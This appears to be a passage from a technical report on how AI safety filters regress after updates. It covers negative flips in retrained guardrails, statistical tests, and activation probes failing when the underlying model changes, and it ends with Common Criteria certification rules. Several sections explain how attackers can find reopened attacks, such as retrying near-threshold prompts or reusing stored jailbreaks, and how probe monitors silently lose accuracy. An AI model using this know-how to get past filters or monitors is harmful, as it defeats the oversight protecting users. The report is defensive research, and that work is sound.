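| Role-play (round 5) | 84.1 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation (round 6) | 58.0 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 97.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation benchmark | 77.0 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
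| S-Eval | 93.7 | 92.3 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 94.9 | 93.6 | 94.7 |

Once the guardrail had learned a threat, its score on that threat never fell by more than 0.8 points in a round. This is good evidence that retraining on all the old data works, at least over six rounds and on these test sets.

In round 5, the first attempt at version 5 scored 1.5 to 2 points lower than version 4 on all four earlier threats. Sangfor's release rule accepted losses of this size and rejected the attempt only because it scored 93.5 on role-play. The rule would have released it with a score of 95. Extra training then raised the role-play score to 98.4 and recovered most of the points lost on the earlier threats.

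Version 6 scored higher than version 0 on five of the six general benchmarks and slightly lower on OpenAI's. The largest fall in one round was 4 points on OpenAI's benchmark, after the guardrail was trained on gambling. But the release rule does not include these benchmarks, so even a 20-point fall would not have stopped a release. Ming and colleagues also mention a release review but do not explain what it checks.

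### Counting negative flips

As with Anthropic's stored attacks, a developer can find the attacks that an update reopens only by comparing the two versions prompt by prompt. The term "negative flip" goes back to work on image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020). For a safety filter, the negative flips that matter most are harmful prompts that the old version caught and the new one misses. With every quantity as a share of all harmful prompts:

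new miss rate = old miss rate + negative flips − corrected misses

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for the accuracy of malware detectors.

Suppose a developer tests two versions on 10,000 harmful prompts. The old version misses 100 of them. The new one corrects 50 of these misses but makes 30 new ones:

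| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version catches** | 9,870 | 30 |
| **Old version misses** | 50 | 50 |

The new version misses 80 prompts, so the miss rate falls from 1% to 0.8%. But 30 attacks that used to fail now work. An update that corrected 20 misses and introduced none would have the same miss rate, so readers could not distinguish the two updates from published miss rates alone.

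Reopened attacks are worrying because people may already know them. *MADAR* (2025) describes the same problem in malware detection, where attackers can reuse old malware, or slightly altered versions, once an updated detector no longer detects it.

Ming and colleagues do not report negative flips, but some of their results imply a minimum number. Three of their test sets reproduce published attacks and contain only harmful prompts. False positives are impossible on these sets, so the number of misses can be calculated from the F1 score. If misses rise between versions, the number of negative flips is at least as large as the increase.

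One of these sets has 500 attacks that use logical and mathematical notation. Version 1 missed 179 of them and version 2 missed 226, so version 2 missed at least 47 attacks that version 1 had caught. The training in that round was about territorial claims, and the F1 score on this set fell by 7.4 points, the largest one-round fall in the paper's results. The rule covers only threats that Sangfor has already dealt with, and Sangfor did not add this technique to its list of threats until round 6, so the fall had no effect on the release.

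Another set has 500 attacks in classical Chinese, a technique Sangfor did treat as a known threat from round 1. Version 3 missed 26 of them, version 4 missed 51, and version 5 missed 65. Over those two rounds, the score on Sangfor's own classical Chinese test set rose slightly. The F1 score on the reproduced attacks fell by less than 3 points each time, so the release rule would have allowed both drops even if it had covered this set. A test set built from one company's traffic can miss a regression on the same technique when someone else writes the prompts.

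### Testing whether the average has changed

In the example of 10,000 prompts, the improvement from 100 misses to 80 could be luck. McNemar's test checks this using only the prompts on which the two versions disagree. The new version is right on 50 of these 80 prompts (not the same 80 as its misses) and wrong on 30. If the versions had the same true miss rate, each would be equally likely to be right on any of these prompts, and the chance of the new version being wrong on 30 or fewer would be about 1.7%. The improvement is therefore probably real.

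Using pairs makes the test more sensitive. If the developer treated 100 in 10,000 and 80 in 10,000 as results from separate samples, the chance of seeing an improvement this large if the versions were equally good would be about 7%. The 9,920 prompts on which the versions agree don't show which version is better, and they only add noise to the unpaired comparison.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version of the test to check whether an optimised language model is worse than the original. Among the cases where only one of the two models is right, the test estimates the share that the optimised model gets wrong and checks whether the true share is above one half. In the example, the new version gets 30 of 80 such cases wrong, or 37.5%, so the test gives no sign of degradation.

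That answer is correct but not enough for a safety filter, because the test weighs losses against gains, and an attacker can use the 30 reopened attacks no matter how many others the developer has closed. The developer doesn't need a statistical test for stored attacks. It can list the flips and have someone look at each one before release.

### What zero flips can establish

Even if the list contains no flips, they could still occur on prompts the developer did not test. Let *p* be the true rate of negative flips. The chance of seeing none in *N* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 prompts without a flip, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about 0.1%.

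Small test sets give much weaker bounds. Even with no flips on Sangfor's 128 prompts about dangerous safety advice, the flip rate could be as high as 2.3%. The prompts also have to be independent, unlike Anthropic's many variations on 25 biology questions. If all the variations on a question succeeded or failed together, the bound would be about 11%, however many prompts the developer ran.

This result is useful for ordinary traffic when the test set is large and varied. If future harmful prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts, the updated filter will handle fewer than one in 1,000 of them worse than the old one did. Independence and a similar mix are reasonable assumptions for many users who don't know about the filter or don't try to defeat it.

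They are poor assumptions for an attacker, who is looking for the prompts on which the two versions differ. If the flip rate is 0.1%, even an attacker who tries 3,000 prompts at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one flip. That is the same number of prompts that reassured the developer, and a program can send them quickly.

Attackers can also do better than guessing by retrying prompts that the old version blocked. Someone who spent days trying to get past it has a collection of these, and many may have come close. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that a small shift in a classifier's decision boundary is enough to change its verdict on inputs near that boundary. In the hypothetical filter from earlier, a prompt that scored 0.52 may pass after retraining, while one that scored 0.98 probably won't. Random harmful prompts mostly get high scores,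 so a random test set may contain few of the prompts most likely to flip. Developers can partly address this by keeping blocked prompts that scored just above the threshold and running them on each new version.

Close calls are only a rough guide, though. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for quick ways to predict which inputs a new language model would get wrong after the old one had got them right. One idea was that these flips would be most likely where the two versions' outputs or internal states differ most. The researchers found no signal that works universally. A developer should therefore run the whole test set on both versions, not only the inputs that look risky. This takes little compute for a small classifier.

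### Repeating the search

The best test against an attacker who adapts is to repeat the search for attacks on the new version. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) defines regression this way for image classifiers. For each image, a program searches for a tiny change that makes the old classifier fail, then searches again from scratch against the new one. If the first search fails and the second succeeds, the result is a "robustness negative flip". Similarly, a new guardrail may fail on a prompt that nobody tried on the old one, and replaying stored attacks, as Anthropic did, would not find that prompt.

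Angioni and colleagues compared seven published image classifiers on 2,000 test images. They found that a classifier with better average robustness could still be fooled by attacks on images where its predecessor had resisted them. These failures rarely coincided with mistakes on the unaltered images, so a developer who tested only unaltered images would have missed nearly all of the failures.

Guardrails can also perform very differently on ordinary and adversarial tests. In the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, WildGuard and the larger Granite Guardian had similar F1 scores on financial content, 86.5 and 85.0. But when the researchers added adversarial text to harmful prompts that both guardrails had caught, WildGuard missed 3.6% of them and Granite Guardian missed 84.2%. These are competing products, not successive versions of one filter. Still, a company that replaced WildGuard with Granite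 Guardian because their F1 scores were similar would have lost most of its protection against these attacks without noticing.

A filter developer could apply the same definition by running an automated attacker against both versions with the same list of harmful tasks and the same number of attempts. Anthropic came close to this when it reran its attacker on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although its published comparison gives overall success rates, not flips on individual tasks.

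Such attackers are partly random. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding on any task, and the developer runs it twice against the same filter. On about 4.8% of the tasks, it will fail the first time and succeed the second, which looks like a regression even though the filter hasn't changed. Running the attacker several times on each task, for both versions, helps to distinguish real changes from chance.

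### How often updates cause regressions

The closest published measurements come from malware detection, because companies constantly retrain detectors and attackers adapt to them. Ghiani and colleagues updated Android malware detectors with each new three months of app data. Depending on the detector and training method, up to 3–6% of malware samples went from detected to missed because of an update, even when the detector's average performance did not decline.

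Retraining on all the old data, as Sangfor does, reduced negative flips, where a new version misses malware that the previous one caught, but did not eliminate them. On one dataset, negative flips affected 3.2% of malware when each version was trained only on new apps, and 1.2% when it was trained on everything. At the lower rate, a test set of 10,000 attacks would include 120 that the old version blocked and the new one missed.

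*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool for finding regressions in general text classifiers, such as those that judge whether a review is positive. The tool edits the text in ways that should either leave the answer unchanged or change it predictably, then checks whether each version responds correctly. To keep ordinary errors out of the comparison, it uses only examples whose original text both versions classify correctly. In a pilot with four versions of a classifier, Hossain and colleagues found 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under their settings.

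All 16 regressions involved trivial edits: extra spaces, different capitals or typing errors. People trying to get past a safety filter can easily make such edits, so the result is relevant even though the pilot did not test safety filters. Most regressions came from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Reducing the classifier's numerical precision, a common way to make it run faster, caused only one. This is mildly reassuring for updates meant to change only speed, but one regression is enough to show that they need a test.

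In the most striking case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of examples on which extra spaces left the answer unchanged fell from 69% to 45%. The first version was weak, however. The task has three possible answers, and a classifier whose answers depend little on the text can give the same one before and after an edit. Part of the fall may have occurred because the new version's answers depend more on the text.

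Kang and colleagues report a similar trade-off in guardrails. They benchmark 19, but their claim that newer versions do worse on common kinds of harm comes from one family, Meta's LlamaGuard, on rules for Instagram. The average F1 score over 23 kinds of harm rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth, and the score for misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69. But the score for hate speech peaked at 0.78 in the third version and fell to 0.73 in the fourth.

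A drop of 0.04 in one category is weak evidence for a general rule about guardrails. LlamaGuard's collapse on data protection rules, shown in the earlier table, is much stronger evidence that a new version can regress. Neither result shows how often new versions regress in other guardrail families.

### Training methods that limit regressions

Yan and colleagues proposed a way to reduce negative flips during training. The new classifier learns from labelled examples as usual, but it also incurs a penalty when its output differs from the old classifier's. For each example, the penalty is:

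weight × ½ × (new output − old output)²

The weight is larger on examples that the old version judged correctly, so training favors keeping correct decisions but still allows the new version to change wrong ones. The researchers also found that using several old models together as the reference reduced flips further without making the new model less accurate.

Ghiani and colleagues tried this method on malware detectors. It roughly halved the flips in many cases, but the detectors often caught less malware. With one common training method on their larger dataset, flips fell from 2.9% of malware to 1.8%, and the share of malware caught fell from 85.0% to 81.2%. Detection fell on this dataset by 3 to 7 percentage points with every training method they combined with the penalty. False alarms became less common.

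By the miss-rate equation, a training method that prevents some negative flips still increases total misses if it prevents a larger number of corrections. The weights Ghiani and colleagues used probably contributed to this. They gave a weight of 1.5 to examples the old detector had judged correctly and 1 to the rest, so training also pulled the new detector quite strongly towards the old one's mistakes. This could be a bad tradeoff for a filter that needs an update because it misses a new attack.

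*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* describes a method that keeps a classifier confident about its old categories while it learns new ones. According to the paper, the classifier may then learn the new categories less well. If Sangfor used such a method to add gambling as a category of harm, it might protect its scores on classical Chinese but classify the gambling cases that prompted the update less accurately.

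Angioni and colleagues extend the approach to attacks. During training, a program repeatedly searches for altered images that fool the new classifier. The penalty for departing from the old classifier applies only where the old one resisted the attack. Elsewhere, the new classifier can imitate a third, more robust one. In their experiments, this limited both ordinary and robustness flips better than Yan and colleagues' method did. The search adds computation to training, so they used a fast and fairly weak attack. It is unclear how well this would work for language, because an image attack of this kind can change each pixel only within a small, fixed limit, while someone rewriting a prompt has no such limit.

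A simpler option is to keep the old version running. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions methods that save the old model's predictions and choose between old and new for each input. A safety filter can simply block any request that either version flags. Everything the old version catches then stays blocked, so there are no negative flips on harmful prompts.

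Running both versions takes more computation and can increase false positives. If each version flags 1% of benign prompts, the pair will flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how much they overlap. It also doesn't help when the update is meant to stop false positives, since the old version would still produce them.

When a developer patches a filter against a newly reported attack, running the old version alongside the retrained one has an advantage over retraining alone. Any prompt that gets past both versions must get past the old one, so the old version's red-teaming result still applies to the pair, as long as the rest of the product stays the same. Suppose version 1.0 of a filter has had 400 hours of red-teaming. The developer could release the retrained version immediately, keep version 1.0 running alongside it while red-teamers test the new version for two weeks, and then switch version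 1.0 off.

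## Filters left unchanged while the model beneath them is updated

Sangfor could test each new version of its guardrail against the last. An unchanged filter can also get worse when the developer updates the underlying model. Activation probes are the most vulnerable because an updated model computes different activations for the same prompt.

Developers generally retrain their probes for an entirely new model, but they may be less likely to do so after compressing a model to run more cheaply, fine-tuning it for a customer or installing a minor release. The old probe still runs after such a change, without an error message.

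### From activations to a verdict

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The simplest probe is a linear classifier on the hidden states of one layer. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, built theirs in four steps:

1. They ran 4,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign, through the model and averaged each prompt's hidden states over its tokens. This gives one list of numbers per prompt.
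2. They rescaled each number using its mean and standard deviation across the training prompts.
3. They fitted a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum, plus a constant, tends to be high for harmful prompts and low for benign ones. This sum is the prompt's score.
4. They scored a separate set of benign prompts and set the threshold at the lowest score that at most 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts, this is close to the tenth-highest score.

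After an update, the filter's weights, rescaling and threshold stayed the same and were applied to the new model's hidden states. But the threshold from step 4 depends on the scores benign prompts got with the old model.

For example, suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve with a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts. An update then moves every score by the same amount:

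| Change in every score | False-positive rate | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 25% | 0.983 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 4.7% | 0.983 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 63% | 0.983 |

Adding 1 to every score keeps the prompts in the same order, so AUROC does not change. But the threshold is still 2.33, so benign prompts that used to score between 1.33 and 2.33 now reach it. The case in the last row is more dangerous, and harder to notice because users don't complain when false alarms disappear.

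### What released updates did to the threshold

Shire and Kim tested 16 updates between public versions of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used two datasets for two of the updates, which makes 18 combinations of update and dataset, or "cells". They count a cell as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubles or falls to half or less.

In the first phase of the study, the rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cells. In the second, it rose that far in 2 of 9 cells and fell that far in one. AUROC moved by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18. These are some of the results:

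| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

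The first row is the largest rise, from an average of 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio is a little higher than these two figures suggest because Shire and Kim average it over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.)

Most of the failures were over-blocking. In all ten cells where the false-positive rate at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts on this test. The exception is the last row, where the probe caught about half as many harmful prompts as before. AUROC barely changed in either case, so a developer who looked only at AUROC could not have told whether the filter had become stricter or more permissive.

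The direction of the failure seems to depend partly on how the developer builds the probe, so we can't conclude that updates usually make probes stricter. Shire and Kim also tried a probe that uses the hidden state at the last position of the formatted prompt instead of an average over the user's words. In the second phase, this probe's false-positive rate fell by at least half in three cells and doubled in none. They chose this probe's layer and training settings separately, so the position may not be the only cause.

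The two phases also differ in too many ways to compare directly. Most first-phase updates turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chat model, and the researchers gave both models the bare prompt. Most second-phase updates start from a chat model, and the prompts use the chat formatting the model expects. The datasets differ too, and only the second phase had a preset rule for choosing updates. In both second-phase cells where the rate doubled, the text around the user's prompt changed along with the model.

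The second phase is probably closer to what developers do, since few would replace a base model with a chat model under a working filter. Four of its updates replace a released chat model with its successor. One of these more than doubled the false-positive rate, and another cut it by more than half. Four later training steps within the OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 model families changed the rate much less, to between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value. The samples are tiny, but they give little reason to assume that a version upgrade is harmless.

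The count of damaged cells is less certain than the largest changes. Shire and Kim chose the factor of two after seeing their first scores, and in four of the ten cells where the rate doubled on average, it less than doubled on some random splits. The Mistral and Gemma changes in the table are well outside this range of uncertainty.

### Checks that use stored prompts

Shire and Kim compared several ways a developer could look for this damage, using 156 combinations of a first-phase cell and a layer. About 103 of these were damaged on an average split of the benign prompts.

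The rule based on AUROC raises an alarm if AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or has ended below 0.70. The main alternative needs only the benign prompts that the developer used to set the threshold *T*. The developer scores them with the updated model, takes the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the scores, and treats them as a bell curve:

estimated false-positive rate = P(*Z* ≥ (*T* − *μ*) / *σ*), where *Z* is a standard normal variable.

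The check raises an alarm if this estimate is at least double, or at most half, the estimate for the old model. In the example above, suppose an update raises the benign mean from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. The estimate rises from 1% to 6.4%. It would have risen to only 3.4% if the mean alone had changed, so the check has to use both the mean and the standard deviation.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
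|---|---|---|
| Rule based on AUROC | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Direct count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| General test for any change in benign scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |

This comparison somewhat disadvantages AUROC, because Shire and Kim define damage by the false-positive rate, which AUROC does not measure. But a stricter limit on falls in AUROC would not solve the problem, because for Gemma 2, AUROC rose slightly while the false-positive rate increased nearly sevenfold.

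The direct count did about as well as the estimate and is simpler, but it needs a reasonably large set of prompts. With 1,000 stored prompts, a 1% target is about 10 flagged prompts, and the verdict depends on whether that count has risen to 20 or fallen to 5.

The stored set should also include benign prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, because a developer who tests only ordinary prompts can miss a large rise in false positives on these. When Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary prompts rose by only 17%, but it flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe prompts in the XSTest test set, which are written to include alarming words.

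### Resetting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the developer can set a new threshold the same way as the old one, using the updated model's scores for the stored benign prompts. This doesn't require changing the probe or labeling anything. In all nine first-phase cells, resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

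Resetting the threshold to restore the old false-positive rate does not also restore the old miss rate. Where detection rose most, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 79.1% after it, because it was flagging more prompts of every kind. With the new threshold, it caught 35.1%, slightly less than before the update.

Benign prompts also can't show whether the filter has started to miss more harmful prompts. Suppose that in the bell-curve example an update lowers the average harmful score from 3 to 2 and leaves the benign scores unchanged. The false-positive rate stays at 1%, so a reset would not move the threshold, but the miss rate rises from 25% to 63%. AUROC would fall from 0.983 to 0.921, and the rule that performed badly above would raise an alarm. The Qwen update is a milder case. The false-positive rate barely changed, but the share of harmful prompts the probe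 caught fell by 4.6 percentage points.

So the better check is to run the harmful and benign test prompts through the updated model and measure both rates at the threshold in use. Anyone who trained a probe should already have such prompts, and the labels are still correct because the prompts have not changed. For a probe, this takes one pass through the model, without generating answers.

All these checks assume that nobody has tampered with the stored prompts or the update itself, since either could hide a weakened filter.

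Even if the rates matched, the old red-teaming result would not carry over. An update changes the scores of different prompts by different amounts, so some attacks that used to fail may now work, as with a retrained filter.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Some updates are much riskier than others. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) compared two common kinds. Quantisation stores or computes a model's numbers with less precision to save memory and time. Fine-tuning trains the model further, in this case with LoRA, a method that needs little computation because it adds only a small set of new weights. Duan trained probes for four tasks on two models, then tested the unchanged probes after twelve updates, at six layers and with five versions of each probe. This gave 2,520 usable results.

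AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the variant, but in only 1% to 3% after quantisation. Fine-tuning also left AUROC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable, in about one case in seven, while none of the 840 quantised cases fell that low. A likely reason is that developers design quantisation to preserve the model's outputs but use fine-tuning to change them.

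The probe's task mattered almost as much. Across all updates, a large drop occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests, and only 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. A good result for one probe is therefore weak evidence about the others on the same model.

A modest fall in AUROC can accompany a large fall in recall at a strict threshold. For the probes that detect harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but the median fall in recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 10 percentage points. Resetting the threshold would not restore the lost recall, because the comparison already holds the false-positive rate at 1%.

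Duan's results look worse than those of Shire and Kim, who found no large fall in AUROC in any of their 18 cells. The two studies used different models and tasks. Duan also pooled six layers, while Shire and Kim's main results come from the layer that worked best before the update. They found larger falls at other layers, up to 0.106. But when Shire and Kim did their own LoRA fine-tuning, the median AUROC fell by only 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's study, and they could not explain the difference. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned models to refuse requests, and Shire and Kim quote average falls of 5.1 to 9.7 points, on a scale of 100, from that work. It is probably safest to expect ranking to survive fine-tuning only some of the time.

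Making the underlying model safer can also make its filter less reliable. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on ordinary instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 25 training steps on one safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for ordinary instructions. Longer training did not increase the damage, so a developer can't assume a brief fine-tune is harmless. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

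### Repairing or replacing the probe

When a probe fails after fine-tuning, the information it needs is usually still in the model. Duan retrained some of the failed probes on the fine-tuned model's activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

An easier repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. The method repaired all 111 cases that needed it in Duan's test. However, Duan counts a repair as successful if it recovers half the lost AUROC or brings AUROC above 0.70, which is a low bar for a safety filter. Shire and Kim tried two such maps, each in the same 27 cases, nine of which were their own fine-tunes. One map left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and the other did so in 13. A developer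 who uses this repair still has to measure the rates at the threshold.

Bakker and Louizos propose a probe that developers could move between models more easily. It uses a fixed set of a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describes each new prompt by how far its activations are from those of each anchor. A different model computes different activations, but developers can compute the same kind of list of distances from them. On average, probes moved this way kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance that they had on the original model.

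That average includes some sizeable losses. On one set of safety prompts, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 even with the best method tested for choosing which model's probe to move. Moving a probe could save a developer from collecting new training labels, but the results do not justify keeping the old threshold.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, is more optimistic and concludes that developers can reuse a base model's probes on models built from it. He moved probes unchanged from four base models to chat and reasoning models built on them. The direction in activation space that separates unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. His conclusion is reasonable for ranking prompts, but the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, which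 would be unacceptable in most products.

### Why simulated drift looks so much worse

The most alarming figures come from an experiment that did not update any model. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from a model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers much like the averaged hidden states above. They then altered the embeddings of the test comments by adding random noise, shifting them in a fixed direction or rotating them. Alterations of about 2% reduced AUROC from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

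The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and they made 72% of their errors with confidence above 0.8. Average confidence is easy to track on live traffic without labels, but a developer who watched only that would probably not have noticed the collapse.

The 2% figure is harder to interpret. In Sahoo and colleagues' formula for random noise, 0.02 is the typical change in each coordinate of an embedding of length 1. One of their models produces embeddings with 896 coordinates. Independent changes of that size would have a combined length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6 and turn the embedding by roughly 30 degrees, not the one degree they mention. If their code follows the formula, the drift was far larger than 2% of the embedding's length.

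The kind of change matters as well as its size. Random noise moves each comment in a different direction, which changes how the comments rank by score. A real update applies the same new weights to every prompt, and similar prompts tend to move together. Their ranking can therefore stay the same while the whole group shifts relative to the threshold, as Shire and Kim found. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may cause a different kind of drift.

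They recommend retraining such classifiers after every model update. That may be good practice, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. The tests on real updates support a more limited rule, that developers should retest the probe after every update and retrain it if the results are poor.

### Filters that read only text

None of these tests covers filters whose only input is text. Duan notes that developers can reuse such filters across models more easily. If a filter receives only users' prompts, updating the underlying model does not change its input, so the filter will give every prompt the same score as before. Its miss rate and false-positive rate on the old test set stay exactly the same, as long as the product does not change the text it passes to the filter.

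The red-teaming result does not carry over so easily, even for this filter. A universal jailbreak has to get past the filter and get useful answers from the model. Red-teamers may have found prompts that the filter let through but the old model refused or answered badly. Those prompts could work on a more capable or more compliant model, so a developer should keep them and try them on the new one.

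Output filters are more exposed to a model update because the new model writes differently. Its answers may be longer, use another format or describe the same harmful steps in less obvious words. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence that these differences matter. The researchers tested five guardrails on answers from eight language models, with and without the retrieved documents that many products add to a user's question to help the model answer it.

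Adding harmless Wikipedia passages changed 8.4% of the guardrails' verdicts on answers. The rate depended on which model had written the answer, and the pattern differed between guardrails. Answers from Gemma 7B led to the fewest changed verdicts for two versions of Llama Guard and the most for a guardrail based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. So a guardrail that is stable on one model's answers may be less stable on another's. However, the experiment did not measure how many harmful answers each guardrail missed from each model. It also compared different models rather than successive versions of one model, which may write more similarly.

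An input filter can lose its exemption if the text it receives changes. When the researchers in the same study added the documents to harmful questions, the guardrails changed 10.9% of their verdicts, and 72% of those changes were from correct to wrong. If a model update comes with a new search feature or different instructions around the user's prompt, the developer has to check whether the filter now receives different text.

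An output filter can also let more harmful answers through even if its miss rate stays the same. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests and the old model refuses 90% of them. If the filter misses 1% of the 100 harmful answers, one gets through. If the new model refuses only half of the requests, it produces 500 harmful answers, and the filter will miss about five.

To recheck an output filter, the developer has to run the old test prompts through the updated model and have someone label the new answers. Reusing stored answers takes less work, but it only tests the filter on the old model's writing. A probe on users' prompts is easier to recheck in this respect because the old labels still hold.

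## Common Criteria: how a certified security product keeps its certificate after a change

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards, payment terminals and network equipment. The developer writes a security target, which describes the threats the product should withstand and lists its security requirements. An independent laboratory checks the product against this document and tests it with attacks. If the product passes, a certification body issues a certificate for the exact version the laboratory examined. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets up the EU's version of the scheme, refers to seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Evaluators examine the design in more depth at higher levels.

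When the maker of a certified product fixes a bug, the fixed version is no longer the one on the certificate. AI developers mostly decide for themselves how to handle such changes, but makers of certified products have to follow the rules on "assurance continuity" published by the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB). The current text is version 3.1, from February 2024, which Japan's certification scheme has translated as CCDB's *保証継続* (2024). An older English version, CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), has the same three procedures and most of the same examples. National schemes can add their own requirements.

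### Maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment

Maintenance is for minor changes. The developer writes an impact analysis report arguing that the change does not weaken the grounds for trusting the product. If the certification body agrees, it adds the new version to the product's public listing and publishes a short report on what changed. The old certificate then covers both versions. The developer runs its usual regression tests, but normally no laboratory tests the new version by attacking it.

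Re-evaluation is for major changes. A laboratory examines the changed product, reusing earlier results for the unchanged parts, and the certification body issues a new certificate. The new version becomes the baseline for judging later changes. A developer who expects a change not to qualify for maintenance can go straight to re-evaluation without writing an impact analysis.

Re-assessment is for a product that hasn't changed while attacks on it have improved. The laboratory that did the original evaluation updates its list of possible weaknesses and runs new penetration tests where necessary. It can also reconsider weaknesses it originally thought too hard to exploit. This procedure would apply to the fifth event in the hypothetical filter's history, where someone publishes an attack that no red-teamer had tried.

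The certificate holder decides whether to ask for a re-assessment and whether to publish the report. The consequences depend on both the result and that choice:

| Result | Report published | Report not published |
|---|---|---|
| Product still reaches its original level of resistance | Certificate's validity extended | No change |
| Product falls short | Certificate stays valid, but the lower level becomes public | Certificate no longer valid |

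In Japan, the holder has to choose at the time of application whether the report will be published, and can't switch to publication later. A company therefore can't keep the report private until it knows the result is good and then claim the extension. The EU is stricter about failures. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amends the 2024 rules, the certification body should withdraw the certificate after an unsuccessful re-assessment, though it may issue a new one with a different scope.

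CCDB warns that maintenance gives no assurance about attacks discovered since the original certificate, because the impact analysis looks only at what the developer changed. Buyers could easily miss this limit. A version added to the listing yesterday may have had no independent testing against attacks discovered in the past four years. Similarly, a developer may correctly show that a patch made a safety filter no weaker, but the filter may still be inadequate against attacks discovered since its original evaluation.

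### Writing the impact analysis

A worked example in IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* (2023) shows what a certification body expects. IPA is the Japanese government agency that runs the country's certification scheme. In the example, a product takes about ten seconds to show an error message after it loses its connection to a client during authentication. The developer shortens this to three seconds. The analysis then goes through five steps:

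1. The developer identifies the certified version and all the evidence behind its certificate, such as specifications, manuals and test records.
2. It describes the change in enough detail for an outsider to follow the later argument.
3. It goes through the evidence to find what the change affects. Here the specification of the authentication function needs an update, and so does the administrator's manual, which mentions the ten seconds.
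4. It works out how to update each affected item and reruns tests where necessary.
5. It concludes whether each change is minor or major, and then judges all the changes together.

The developer in the example argues that nothing else happens during the seven seconds it has removed. The error number stays the same, no other process depends on the timing, and an administrator who sees the message should respond as before. In IPA's example, the change counts as minor.

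IPA asks for this much argument over seven seconds because small changes can have indirect effects. A small edit to a start-up script can upset the timing that other functions rely on. Changing one module may alter the error code from a security function that the module calls only indirectly. IPA therefore wants developers to look deeper into the product than the original evaluation did, and may ask for more evidence when they write only that a change "is thought not to have an impact".

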